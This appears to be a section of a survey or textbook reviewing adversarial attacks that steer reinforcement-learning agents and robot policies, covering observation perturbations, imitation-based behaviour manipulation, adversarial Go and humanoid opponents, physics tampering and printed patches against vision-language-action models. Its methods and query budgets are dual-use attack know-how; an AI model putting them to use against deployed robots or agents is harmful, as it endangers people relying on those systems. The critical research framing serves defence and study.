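Lin and colleagues used random sequences of actions to generate target states, which avoided the bias of picking targets by hand. The agent can reach these targets, at least if the game unfolds in the same way again. But an attacker who wants to cause a particular crash may need the agent to follow a long, precise sequence of actions, which random actions rarely produce. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how often the attack could reach a state that someone would want to force.

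Random targets may also be close to states the agent would have reached without the attack. Over ten steps of Pong, random actions move the paddle only a little, and if neither player hits the ball in that time, its path doesn't depend on what the agent does. The agent's normal play could then end on almost the same screen as the target, and the attack would be counted as a success even if it had little effect.

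Lin and colleagues do not report how often the unattacked agent, run from the same starting points, ends within the tolerance, or how often an agent that acts at random does. Without such a baseline, it is impossible to say how much of the 70% is due to the attack. The attack is powerful if the unattacked agent would have reached the target in 10% of trials, but adds little if it would have done so in 60%.

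A test in which the attacker controls the actions directly would also have helped. An attack can fail because the perturbation didn't produce the planned action or because the plan was wrong. The researchers blame the planning in Seaquest and ChopperCommand, which is plausible, but the reported results don't separate the two causes. In a game with random enemies, even repeating the original actions might not reproduce the target screen.

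The criterion for reaching the target is also unclear. An attack counted as successful if the Euclidean distance between the final and target screens, normalised by the image resolution, was at most 1. The paper doesn't give the scale of the pixel values or explain exactly how it normalises the distance. Suppose two 84-by-84 Pong screens have pixel values up to 255 and differ only in the position of the ball, which changes eight pixels by 150 each. The distance between them is 150 × √8, or about 424. Dividing by the number of pixels, 7,056, gives 0.06, so the attack would succeed even though the ball is in the wrong place. Dividing by the square root of 7,056 gives about 5, so the attack would fail.

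There were ten starting points for each horizon, and the paper doesn't mention repeated runs, so each success rate may come from only ten trials. If so, seven successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 35% and 93%.

These gaps don't undermine the method itself, because each part works on its own. Video models can predict simple games over short periods, the cross-entropy method is a standard planner, and forcing a single action is no harder than forcing an image label. Based on the experiment, an attacker can probably steer an agent over short distances in predictable games, but the 70% figure is much less reliable than this general conclusion.

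### Giving a planning agent a false goal

More recent work includes most of the missing comparisons, though for a different kind of agent. In *Spoofing the Latent State*, Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) attacked LeWorldModel, a system that plans its actions instead of following a trained policy. An encoder turns a camera image and a picture of the goal into short vectors. A second network, the world model, predicts how the image's vector will change under a given sequence of actions. The system then uses the cross-entropy method to find the actions whose predicted result is closest to the goal's vector.

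The attacker changes only the goal and leaves the victim to plan how to reach it, whereas Lin and colleagues had to do the planning themselves. In the main test, Push-T, the system pushes a T-shaped block to the position shown in a goal picture. The attacker makes a second picture with the block about 17 pixels from its correct position, then perturbs the real goal picture, within a limit on the change to each pixel, until the encoder gives it nearly the same vector as the second picture. This is the same idea as the attack that made an image decoder draw a different picture. It requires the encoder's parameters but no access to the world model or the planner, and takes about half a second. The attacker perturbs the goal picture once, before the system starts to move, and does not alter the camera images.

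| Goal picture given to the system | Block reaches the true goal |
| --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 87.0% |
| Random noise, up to 8/255 | 87.7% |
| Perturbed, up to 4/255 | 32.3% |
| Perturbed, up to 8/255 | 21.3% |
| Clean picture of the fake goal | 18.3% |

Each figure for the unaltered and perturbed pictures comes from 300 episodes. The first two rows show that the system normally succeeds and that noise doesn't hurt it. The last row shows what would happen if the attacker could replace the picture entirely. The larger perturbation does almost as much damage as that replacement would.

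Because the block could miss the true goal without ending up near the fake position, Bhosikar and colleagues checked where it went. With a budget of 8/255, it finished nearer to the fake position than to the true one in 65% of episodes, compared with 6% for a budget of 1/255. This is good evidence that the attack steers the block, although finishing nearer to a position is a looser test than reaching it.

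Perturbing the live camera images instead, with a budget of 4/255, made the system misjudge where the block was and lowered its success rate to 35.3%. The researchers also tried the goal-picture attack on three other tasks. On two of them, with a budget of 8/255, success fell from 86.0% to 30.0% when an agent had to move between two rooms, and from 61.2% to 26.0% when a robot arm had to reach a position.

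In the remaining task, moving a cube, success fell only from 70.0% to 53.2%, even though the attack fooled the encoder just as well. The cube started close enough to the true goal in 73.2% of the episodes, so the system could often succeed without moving it. A target in the Atari experiment might also have needed little or no steering, and an unattacked baseline would have shown whether it did.

Another control revealed an error in the researchers' method. To make fake goals for the robot arm, they had first redrawn the scene with their own software, which placed the floor pattern slightly differently. Replacing a goal picture with a redrawn version of the same scene, with the arm in the same position, was enough to lower success from 56% to between 27% and 30%. Without this test, they would have attributed the effect of the floor pattern to the attack. They then used real frames from the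 same episode as targets.

The attacker must still be able to alter the digital picture and obtain an image of the false goal. The attack also fixes only the end state and leaves the route to the planner, so the attacker does not control how the agent behaves along the way. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) describes a related attack that gives some of this control. The attacker makes the world model mistake its first observation for another state, chosen so that the best plan from that state is the behaviour the attacker wants.

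## Making an agent follow a chosen behaviour

The enchanting attack controls only where an agent ends up, but an attacker may care about what it does on the way. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who slows a self-driving car at one crossing to cause congestion. This doesn't require the car to crash or miss its destination.

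Researchers usually judge an attack on an agent by how much reward the agent loses, but this attack would reduce the reward only slightly. Suppose the car earns 100 points for arriving and loses 1 point for every minute on the road and 1,000 for an accident. A normal 20-minute trip earns 80 points. If the attacker holds the car up for a minute at the crossing, it earns 79. An attacker who only wanted to reduce the reward would cause an accident instead.

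The attacker needs a target policy to describe the slow car. This policy gives the action the attacker wants in every situation. The attack works to the extent that the victim's actions match the policy's.

### The attacker's own learning problem

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement-learning problem. It consists of states, actions, rewards and the probability p(s′|s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues extended it to the state-adversarial Markov decision process, which adds a set B(s) of false states that an attacker may show the victim when the true state is s. Usually B(s) contains every state in which no number differs from its true value by more than ε. Each step then goes as follows:

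1. The attacker sees the true state, s, and picks a false state, ŝ, from B(s), using a policy ν.
2. The victim sees only ŝ and picks an action, a, using its own policy π.
3. The world moves to a new state. This depends on a and on the true state s, which the attacker has not changed.

Someone watching from outside sees true states and actions, and these follow a composite of the two policies:

(π ∘ ν)(a|s) = Σ_ŝ ν(ŝ|s) · π(a|ŝ)

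Suppose the self-driving car is following another car, and B(s) contains only two false states. In one, the car ahead looks slightly closer than it is, and the victim brakes with probability 0.9. In the other, it looks slightly further away, and the victim brakes with probability 0.2. An attacker who always shows the first state makes the victim brake 90% of the time. One who picks either state with equal probability makes it brake 55% of the time (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2). No attacker can raise the braking probability above 90% or lower it below 20%, because the attacker can only mix the victim's existing responses to the states in B(s).

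For the attacker, this is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. Their "action" is the choice of ŝ, and the victim is part of the environment, much as the opponent is for an agent playing Pong. The probability of moving from s to s′ after showing ŝ is

p̂(s′|s, ŝ) = Σ_a π(a|ŝ) · p(s′|s, a)

An attacker that uses reinforcement learning doesn't need the victim's parameters, because a reinforcement-learning agent can learn without knowing the inner workings of its environment. The attacker must still run many trials against the victim and have a measure of how closely the victim's behaviour matches the target.

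### CopyCAT: one fixed mask for each action

An attacker with more access can avoid this learning problem. Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019), in *CopyCAT*, assume that the attacker knows the victim's parameters and already has a network that behaves as they want. For each action in an Atari game, they compute a single perturbation, called a mask, that should make the victim take that action whatever is on the screen:

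maximise over δ_a: average over screens o of [ log π(a | o + δ_a) ] − α‖δ_a‖, subject to max |δ_a| < ε

The paper's formula has a plus sign before α, which would reward larger masks, although the paper describes the term as a way to keep them small. The masks are universal perturbations designed to produce a chosen output, and they were fitted to 10,000 screens recorded while the victim played.

During a game, the attacker passes the real screens to the target policy, sees which action it chooses and adds the mask for that action to what the victim sees. This takes almost no computation, so the attack could run in real time. It also alters only the newest of the victim's four screens, whereas earlier attacks were designed for an attacker who could also rewrite the three already in the victim's memory.

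Hussenot and colleagues tested the attack on DQN agents playing Space Invaders, HERO and Air Raid. The target policy came from Rainbow, a later training method whose agents score higher in these games. Almost any interference can lower an agent's score, but a DQN agent is unlikely to reach Rainbow's score unless it plays like Rainbow, so the score is a useful test of the attack.

With strong enough masks, the victims took the target action more than 99% of the time, and their average scores reached Rainbow's. With a targeted version of the fast gradient sign method, which computes a new perturbation for every screen, the victims took the target action at most about 75% of the time in Space Invaders. Their scores did not reach Rainbow's in any of the three games.

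Weaker masks that matched 85% of actions also failed to reproduce Rainbow's score. At that rate the victim departs from the chosen behaviour about once every seven steps, and one badly timed move can lose a life. The 85% also overstates the attack's effect, since two agents that have learned the same game will sometimes choose the same action without any interference. The share of matched actions is therefore a poor measure of control over behaviour unless it is close to 100%.

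Full control required a limit of at least 0.04 on the change to each pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the reported mask sizes imply, this is about 10 brightness levels out of 255. The enchanting attack used less than two levels.

Hussenot and colleagues also tried a black-box version on Air Raid. They computed 100 candidate masks per action on four substitute agents trained with the same algorithm, then queried the victim to find the best ones. This worked less well than the white-box attack, and they describe the results as preliminary. To check that such masks aren't limited to simple game graphics, they fitted one to 80 photographs. It made the image classifier VGG16 label 88% of unseen photographs "tiger shark".

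CopyCAT needs a separate mask for every action. This is practical for an Atari game but not for a robot arm, which has infinitely many possible actions.

### RAT: learning the behaviour from comparisons

CopyCAT also requires a finished target policy, and an attacker who wants an unusual behaviour may not have one. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RAT*, train one during the attack from an attacker's preferences. The attacker looks at pairs of short clips of behaviour and says which is closer to what they want. A reward model, r, learns to predict these choices. For clips A and B, it gives the probability of preferring A as

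P(A preferred) = exp(R_A) / ( exp(R_A) + exp(R_B) )

where R_A and R_B are the model's total rewards for the two clips. If the totals are 3 and 2, the predicted probability is about 73%. Ordinary reinforcement learning then finds an "intention policy" that earns a high reward from this model.

A second network learns to falsify the victim's observations so that the victim acts like the intention policy. It minimises

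average over s of [ h(s) · KL( π ∘ ν , π_intention ) ]

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of action probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. The weight h(s), which is also learned, is larger for the states that matter most for the attack. Minimising this loss requires gradients through the victim's network, so the attacker needs white-box access.

The intention policy also has to work in the situations the attacked victim gets into. So during training, the attacked victim starts each episode, and the intention policy takes over at a random moment.

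Bai and colleagues tested RAT on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In eight tests, they tried to make the arm bring an object to within 5 centimetres of a place far from its usual goal. In eight others, they tried to make it do the opposite of what it had learned, such as closing a window instead of opening it. RAT succeeded in 73% to 98% of episodes in the first group and 78% to 99% in the second. Random perturbations succeeded in at most 5.5%.

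SA-RL, an attack that treats the victim as part of the environment, averaged 63% in the first group and 24% in the second, even with the true reward function for the attacker's task. RAT's advantage seems to come from having a behaviour to copy. Removing its intention policy reduced success on four tasks from 80–99% to 0–22%. Removing the weights h(s) lowered success by at most 11 percentage points and slightly raised it on one task.

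In these tests, a program, not a person, compared the clips. It had access to the true reward function, so it always answered correctly, and it made between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons per task. The experiments therefore don't show how well RAT would work with a human attacker, who would make mistakes and might tire long before making 9,000 comparisons.

Bai and colleagues also attacked Decision Transformers, agents that learn from recorded behaviour and predict actions much as a language model predicts words. They made a simulated cheetah run backwards and a two-legged walker balance on one foot. Their pictures of these behaviours show that such control is possible, but not how reliable it is.

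### Learning from demonstrations

The Behavior Imitation Attack, by Yamabe and colleagues, only requires the attacker to supply a few recordings of the desired behaviour, called demonstrations. The attacker does not need the victim's parameters or a description of the reward. The attack builds on imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy an expert.

Ordinary imitation learning adjusts the copying policy by gradient descent. Here the copying policy would be the composite π ∘ ν, and part of it is the victim's network, which the attacker can't see into. Yamabe and colleagues prove a theorem that avoids this obstacle. It applies when the difference D between the two behaviours can be written as a contest:

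D(π ∘ ν, π_target) = max over d of ( E_attacked[ g(d(s, a, s′)) ] − E_target[ f(d(s, a, s′)) ] )

Here d is a discriminator, a network that gives each step of behaviour a score. E_attacked is the average over the attacked victim's behaviour, and E_target is the average over the target's. The functions f and g are fixed and depend on the imitation method. The discriminator is trained to make the expression large by scoring the two kinds of behaviour differently. If even the best discriminator, d*, can't tell the two apart, the attack has succeeded.

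The attacker can influence only the first average, because the target's behaviour doesn't depend on ν. Lowering D for a given discriminator therefore means making g(d*) small on the steps that the victim takes, which is the same as earning a high total of this reward:

R̂(s, ŝ, s′) = −E[ g(d*(s, a, s′)) ] if ŝ is in B(s), and a large negative number otherwise

The average is over the actions the victim might have taken between s and s′. According to the theorem, the attacker's policy that maximises this reward also brings the victim closest to the target. Any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can search for this policy without gradients from the victim.

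The theorem has to be read with some care, because the best discriminator changes whenever the attacker does. If the victim copied the target perfectly, the best discriminator could only guess, every step would get the same score, and the reward would no longer favour one attacker over another. An attacker can't compute the reward once and then maximise it, so the algorithm alternates between the two sides:

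1. The attacker's network proposes a false state, which the algorithm moves inside B(s) if it lies outside.
2. The victim acts on the false state, and the attacker records what happens. This continues for a batch of steps.
3. The discriminator trains to tell these steps from the demonstrations.
4. The attacker's network trains to earn a reward of −log D(s, a), where D(s, a) is the discriminator's probability that the step came from the attacked victim.

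If the discriminator assigns a 90% probability that a step came from the victim, the attacker receives a reward of −ln 0.9, or about 0.1. If the step looks enough like a demonstration to lower that probability to 20%, the reward is about 1.6.

This version is black-box because the discriminator receives the victim's actions. In the no-box version, it receives only pairs of successive states, (s, s′), and the demonstrations contain no actions either. If the arm moves left between two states, the discriminator can classify that movement without the motor command that caused it.

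The attack is more demanding than the name "no-box" suggests. The attacker has to see the true state at every step, replace what the victim sees, and run the victim repeatedly during training, which took about six hours on one high-end graphics card. An attacker who had bought a copy of a robot could do this, but it would be much harder with a victim they were meeting for the first time.

### Results on robot arms, walkers and mazes

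In their main experiment, Yamabe and colleagues also used Meta-World and made victims perform the opposite of the task they had learned. The victim receives a list of numbers, such as the positions of the arm and the object, and the attacker could change each by up to 0.3 standard deviations. The demonstrations covered 20 episodes, though four episodes worked about as well. The table shows the share of 50 episodes in which the victim completed the attacker's task.

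| Attacker's task | Step-by-step attack (white-box) | SA-RL with true reward (black-box) | Imitation (black-box) | Imitation (no-box) | Random noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close window | 8% | 100% | 72% | 74% | 0% |
| Open window | 8% | 6% | 12% | 6% | 0% |
| Close drawer | 68% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 22% |
| Open drawer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Close faucet | 0% | 68% | 68% | 60% | 0% |
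| Open faucet | 0% | 0% | 12% | 8% | 0% |
| Press handle | 16% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| Pull handle | 6% | 92% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Lock door | 4% | 46% | 50% | 42% | 0% |
| Unlock door | 0% | 68% | 64% | 62% | 0% |
| Average | 11% | 58% | 58% | 55% | 2% |

Hiding the victim's actions from the attacker barely reduced the attack's effectiveness. Yamabe and colleagues attribute this to the predictable physics of these tasks, where two successive states nearly determine the action between them. The reduction might be larger in environments with more randomness.

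The step-by-step attack did far worse than the others, even though it had access to the victim's parameters. At each step, it uses projected gradient descent to find the false state that brings the victim's action closest to the target's. CopyCAT takes a similar approach, which worked on Atari because the attacker could force nearly any action. Here, the best available false state often left the victim's action far from the target's. An attacker that learns from whole episodes can accept an imperfect action now if it leads to a state where the victim is easier to steer.

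Learning can't overcome the limits of B(s), however. No attack made a victim open the drawer, and attacks rarely made one open the window or the faucet. Yamabe and colleagues attribute the difficulty with the drawer and the window to how much the target behaviour differs from the victim's own. If a victim never pulls in any of the false states that B(s) allows, no sequence of those states will make it pull.

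The paper's main comparison uses average reward instead of success rates, which makes some failures look like partial successes. In the drawer-opening task, the average reward was 1,445 under the no-box attack, 841 under random noise and 4,713 for the target policy. Meta-World rewards getting closer to the goal, so an attacked agent can collect nearly a third of the target policy's reward without ever opening the drawer.

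RAT's success rates are higher than the imitation attack's, but this is only weak evidence that it is the stronger attack, because the two papers used victims trained with different algorithms. Results for SA-RL, which both papers tested, give an idea of how much the set-ups matter. On the four pairs of opposite tasks that the papers share (windows, drawers, faucets and doors), SA-RL averaged 24% in Bai and colleagues' tests and 49% in Yamabe and colleagues'.

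The attack made victims perform better on tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator that reward an agent for moving quickly to the right. The researchers had deliberately trained the victims to be only moderately fast, as an engineer might limit a car's speed for safety, and the attacker's demonstrations came from a faster agent. The researchers ran a similar test on MiniGrid, a maze in which the victim normally earned less than half the possible reward.

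| Environment | Reward without attack | Imitation attack (black-box) | Target policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MuJoCo, Ant | 3,027 | 4,423 | 4,574 |
| MuJoCo, HalfCheetah | 2,178 | 3,602 | 3,688 |
| MuJoCo, Hopper | 1,405 | 3,198 | 3,513 |
| MiniGrid 8 × 8, coordinates | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| MiniGrid 16 × 16, coordinates | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| MiniGrid 8 × 8, images | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
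| MiniGrid 16 × 16, images | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.98 |

A defender who watched only for lost reward would mistake these attacks for improvements. They are the clearest evidence that this usual measure can fail to detect an attack on behaviour.

The last two rows show the attack's main weakness. When the victim saw the maze as a picture instead of a pair of coordinates, the attack barely changed the reward. The attacker's network then has to choose a value for every pixel at every step, and trial and error is too slow for that. A white-box attack with the same small budget of 3/255 raised the reward to 0.92 in the small maze and 0.94 in the large one, so the victims were just as vulnerable and the budget was not the obstacle. An attacker without the victims' parameters couldn't find the right perturbations. Most robots and cars that use cameras would pose the same problem.

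Time-Discounted Robust Training, a defence from the same paper, makes a policy less sensitive to false states, especially early in an episode.

### Changing the actions themselves

An attacker may be able to tamper with the signals a controller sends to its motors instead of the ones it gets from its sensors. Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied this attack on simulated robots that drive to a goal. The victim sees the true state and chooses an action a, but the attacker adds δ, so the robot carries out a + δ. The attacker's aim is to make the robot reach a different place.

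The attacker again solves a reinforcement-learning problem in which the victim is part of the environment. At each step, the attacker's reward is how much closer the robot has moved to the attacker's goal, minus 1 if the robot is at the victim's own goal. Reaching the attacker's goal earns 1. The attacker trains on a working copy of the victim and doesn't need its parameters.

Lee and colleagues expect changing the motor signals to be harder than falsifying observations, because the victim still receives accurate observations. If the attacker pushes the robot to the right, the next observation shows that it is off course, and the victim steers left. A victim with false observations may never correct the error. But an attacker who controls the observations can only draw out actions that the victim would take in some nearby state, as the drawer tests showed. An attacker who changes the motor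 signals doesn't depend on the victim to choose the right action.

In each test, the robot drove for 1,000 steps and got a new pair of goals whenever it reached either one. The paper labels its results "success rates", but they are evidently the average number of goals reached per episode. The figures below are for goals at least 0.5 units apart.

| Robot | What the attacker sees | Attacker's goals reached | Victim's goals reached |
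| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Point | Actions and full state | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| Point | Actions only | 11.1 | 0.8 |
| Car | Actions and full state | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Car | Actions only | 5.5 | 4.7 |

Both kinds of attacker also observe the distance to their own goal. The simple point robot mostly went to the attacker's goal. With the car, which has more complicated dynamics, even the better attacker reached its goal only slightly more often than the victim reached its own.

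Attackers did better with less information, which is odd because they could have ignored any inputs they didn't need. The training runs suggest that the extra inputs made learning harder. With the point robot, four of five attackers that saw only the actions learned to earn high rewards, compared with two of five that saw everything. Longer training might have closed the gap. Lee and colleagues also found that victims that often chose the most extreme actions available were naturally harder to redirect.

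In this attack, as in the enchanting attack, the attacker chooses where the agent should end up but not how it gets there. The targeted version of *SEBA* (2025) has a narrower goal, which is to push one dimension of the agent's action into a chosen range. For a car, that could mean forcing the steering to the left without determining where the car goes next.

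## Steering policies through opponents and objects

Someone who can edit a car's camera images inside its computer may also be able to send a command to its brakes, which would be simpler and more reliable than using the images to steer its policy. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) make a similar objection to an attack on KataGo, a Go-playing program. The attack made KataGo play badly by adding two moves to the board, but an attacker who can choose an opponent's moves could simply make that opponent resign. The objection also applies to the attacks that Huang and colleagues began with, which alter the numbers just before they reach the network.

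Some attackers can act only through the world that the agent observes. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, point out that a pedestrian can step into the road but can't add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. A financial trader can send orders to an exchange but can't alter the record of other people's orders. In these cases the agent accurately observes a scene that the attacker has arranged.

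### Opponents trained against one victim

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots that play two-player games. In "You Shall Not Pass", a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Other researchers had trained the robots by self-play, in which each agent practises against older versions of its opponent.

The attacker controls the blocker and trains it against the victim, a runner whose policy stays fixed. The victim is therefore part of the attacker's environment, as in the black-box attacks on observations, so ordinary reinforcement learning is enough. The blocker gets a positive reward for winning and a negative one for losing or drawing. It trains for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the victim.

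The resulting blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It never stood up but fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner failed to reach the line even though it only had to get past the blocker.

Two controls help to explain why the adversarial blocker wins. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games, so an unusual opponent is not enough to defeat the runner. The researchers also "masked" a runner by replacing its information about the blocker's position with a fixed, typical value. Normal blockers won 78% of games against the masked runner, more than against an unmasked one, but the masked runner won 99% of its games against the adversarial blocker. The adversarial blocker therefore wins through what the runner observes, not by physically obstructing it.

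The results were less consistent in other games. In a sumo match between humanoids, the attacker loses by falling over, so it learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The attacker won 62% and 45% of games against two other victims, fewer than the best ordinary opponents did. Four-legged robots, whose observations contain fewer numbers, were harder to attack than humanoids.

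Training a victim further against an adversarial opponent protected it from that opponent. But when Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack, they found a new opponent that beat the retrained victim, this time by physically interfering with it.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

These robots were not especially good at their games, and a stronger player might have fewer weaknesses. KataGo is far better than any human professional and learned through self-play, which should expose any weakness that an opponent can easily find.

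KataGo explores possible continuations with a tree search, guided by a network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. The number of visits measures how much it searches before each move. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker can run the network on any position but can't read its parameters. Their adversary uses a similar search, but takes KataGo's moves from KataGo's network instead of its own, so it plans for the moves KataGo is likely to make, including blunders. The adversary trains first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones.

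The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. Under the computer rules that KataGo used, an area doesn't count as a player's territory if it contains enemy stones, even ones that can't avoid capture. The adversary left stones in KataGo's territory, KataGo passed too early, and the adversary then passed and won on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's.

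Because a human player might call this a technicality, Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, then ran the attack again. The second adversary won by capturing stones. It led KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and fail to detect that the ring was about to be captured.

| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
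| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022, with the passing defence | No search | 100% |
| 2022, with the passing defence | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| 2022, without the defence | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2024, after adversarial training | 65,536 | 56% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo at 4,096 visits is much stronger than the best human players. Amateurs beat the adversary, but it also beat other superhuman programs without further training. Human experts learned its strategy well enough to beat several programs consistently.

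The last row comes from *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). KataGo's developer had been adding positions from adversarial games to the training data, including some from two newer adversaries in February 2024. The researchers responded by training an earlier adversary further. The new version produced a larger, oblong ring and still won more than half its games. Its win rate was lower than the original attack's against the undefended program, even though the undefended program used far more search. KataGo's extra training seems to have made the attack harder, but it did not remove the weakness.

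All of these opponents force losses rather than designated states, so they are closer to an untargeted attack than to the enchanting attack. The attacker's reward depends only on the result, so any winning position earns it, and the ring is the route that training happened to find. An attacker could instead reward an opponent for bringing about one particular position, but neither the robot nor the Go experiments tested this.

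### Changing the physics

An attacker can also change how the environment responds to the agent's actions, without altering the actions or the agent's observations. Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this approach to make agents fail in a chosen way. Their goals included making a one-legged robot called Hopper turn over and making a simulated car leave the road and hit an obstacle.

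The attacker picks a target state, s′_t, for step t and looks for altered dynamics, M′, under which the unchanged policy ends up there:

M′ = the M that minimises ‖ s′_t − E[ s_t | π, M, s₀ ] ‖

Here s₀ is the starting state and s_t is the state that the policy π reaches under dynamics M. For Hopper and a running robot called HalfCheetah, the dynamics are the masses of the body parts and their resistance to rotation. For the car, they are the road's friction and bumpiness. No change could exceed 10% of the original value.

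To find M′, the researchers trained a second reinforcement-learning agent that proposes changes to the dynamics. Its reward is one divided by the distance between the state the victim reaches and the target. The attacker must watch the victim act under many different dynamics but doesn't need access to its parameters. The table compares this search with one that tries random changes of the same size.

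| Victim | Distance to target, random search | Distance to target, learned search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 1.89 | 0.0017 |
| HalfCheetah | 7.91 | 5.76 |
| Car | 25.02 | 22.75 |

The attack put Hopper almost exactly in the target state. The other two results are much weaker. HalfCheetah ended only 27% closer to its target than under random search, and the car only 9% closer. Xiao and colleagues call the learned search very effective, partly based on pictures of the final states. But they don't report how far from its target each victim would have ended under normal dynamics, so the distances for HalfCheetah and the car are hard to interpret.

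These targets are more meaningful than the random game screens in the enchanting attack, because a robot that has turned over has clearly failed. The attacker also doesn't tamper with the victim's software. They could instead resurface a stretch of road, but would need an accurate simulator of the car to work out which surface to lay.

### A printed patch in the robot's view

An easier method is to put an object where a robot's camera will see it. Recent work attacks vision-language-action models this way. These models map camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the cup", to the movements of a robot arm. The object is an adversarial patch, a printed picture that can contain anything but covers only a small part of the camera image.

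Most of these models learn by imitation, not from rewards, though some newer ones add reinforcement learning afterwards. OpenVLA, the most common target, learned from a large collection of robot demonstrations. It outputs each movement as a series of tokens, much as a language model outputs words. π0 and π0-FAST also learned from demonstrations, though π0 produces continuous movements instead of tokens. OpenVLA never learned by trial and error, so successful attacks on it show that the weakness is not specific to reinforcement learning.

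Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, present a targeted patch attack called DURA. The attacker picks a fixed action, a*, such as staying still or moving forward, and looks for one patch, p, that produces this action in many scenes and under many instructions:

minimise over p: average over scenes [ Σᵢ wᵢ · loss(aᵢ, aᵢ*) ]

Here aᵢ is one part of the action the model chooses when p is in the scene. The weights wᵢ are 1.0 for changes of position, 0.5 for rotation and 0.2 for the gripper. The search pastes the patch into each scene at a suitable position and angle, for the same reason that over-the-air audio attacks average over many rooms.

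Earlier patches looked like coloured noise. To make a natural-looking one, DURA uses a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise step by step. DURA adds some noise to an ordinary picture and has the model remove it. After each step, it adjusts the picture slightly to lower the loss. It also keeps pulling the result towards the picture the model would have produced without the attack.

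A white-box attacker gets the direction of each nudge from the gradient. A black-box attacker sees only the actions that the robot model chooses, so they try random variants of the picture and estimate the gradient, up to a scale factor, as

average over variants k of [ (loss_k − b) · noise_k ]

where b is a reference value, such as the average loss. Suppose two variants have losses of 3 and 1, and b is 2. The estimate is half of noise₁ minus noise₂, and because the attacker moves the opposite way, the picture becomes less like the first variant and more like the second. DURA tries 2,048 variants for each update and makes 100 updates, or about 205,000 queries per patch.

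Han and colleagues tested the patches on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four sets of tasks for a robot arm. Their "attack success rate" is the share of attempts in which the robot fails its task, whether or not it takes the attacker's target action. They separately measure the share of time steps in which the robot's action matches the target.

| Patch in view | OpenVLA fails task | π0-FAST fails task | OpenVLA's steps that match the target |
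| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 23.5% | 14.5% | 25.0% |
| Ordinary picture | 39.5% | 20.8% | Not reported |
| DURA, black-box | 86.0% | 100% | 67.3% |
| DURA, white-box | 100% | 100% | 82.0% |

The last column is the best evidence of targeted control. The target there was apparently to keep the arm still, which OpenVLA already did a quarter of the time without a patch. Han and colleagues argue that merely inserting a patch can't explain the increase, but they compared their patched scenes only with scenes that had no patch. An ordinary picture made OpenVLA fail more often, and might also have made it keep the arm still more often.

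In a setting reported as "physical", the black-box patches made OpenVLA fail 79.3% of the time. The name comes from making the patches with a version of OpenVLA trained on real-world recordings, but the tests took place in simulation.

The researchers' real-world test used a Franka robot arm that had to put a slice of bread in a basket. The arm stopped when they put the printed patch in view, resumed when they took it away, and stopped again when they put it back. They also report making the arm move forward when it shouldn't, but they don't say how many trials they ran on the real arm or how often the attack succeeded.

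DURA also gives the attacker less control than a target policy would. A fixed patch pushes the robot towards the same action in every situation, so it can freeze an arm but can't guide it through a sequence of different movements.

### Patches that only cause failure

DURA's black-box attacker must query the victim. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) made a patch using one model, without querying the others they tested it on. Their attack is untargeted and mainly pushes the image features that OpenVLA extracts as far as possible from their normal values. One further loss term draws attention from the instruction's words to the patch, and another makes the patch's features resemble phrases such as "pick up" or "left", whatever the instruction is.

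The patch covered about 5% of the image. The table shows how often each victim still completed its LIBERO tasks.

| Victim | No patch | With patch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all four task sets | 98.25% | 5.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, a separate model for each set | 97% | 43.5% |
| π0 | 92% | 86% |

OpenVLA-OFT is OpenVLA fine-tuned differently, so the first two rows measure transfer between closely related models. The patch hardly affected π0, which has a different architecture and different training data. Han and colleagues found something similar when they tested this attack on π0-FAST, where tasks failed 26% of the time with the patch and 14.5% without it. As with speech recognisers, transfer depends heavily on how much the two models have in common. Lu and colleagues also report that a real robot failed every attempt when they put the patch in front of it, but they describe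 only a few trials on three tasks.

*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Xiaofei Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who sees only the first few frames of a robot's task and must then make one patch that works for the rest of it. The attacker needs information from inside the model, including its attention weights.

The attack places the patch where the model's attention to the instruction is strongest, then changes the picture to draw attention away from the objects the instruction names. It also tries 100 possible directions of movement and pushes the arm in the one that would bend its path most sharply. It chooses this direction only to disrupt the movement, and any failed task counts as a successful attack.

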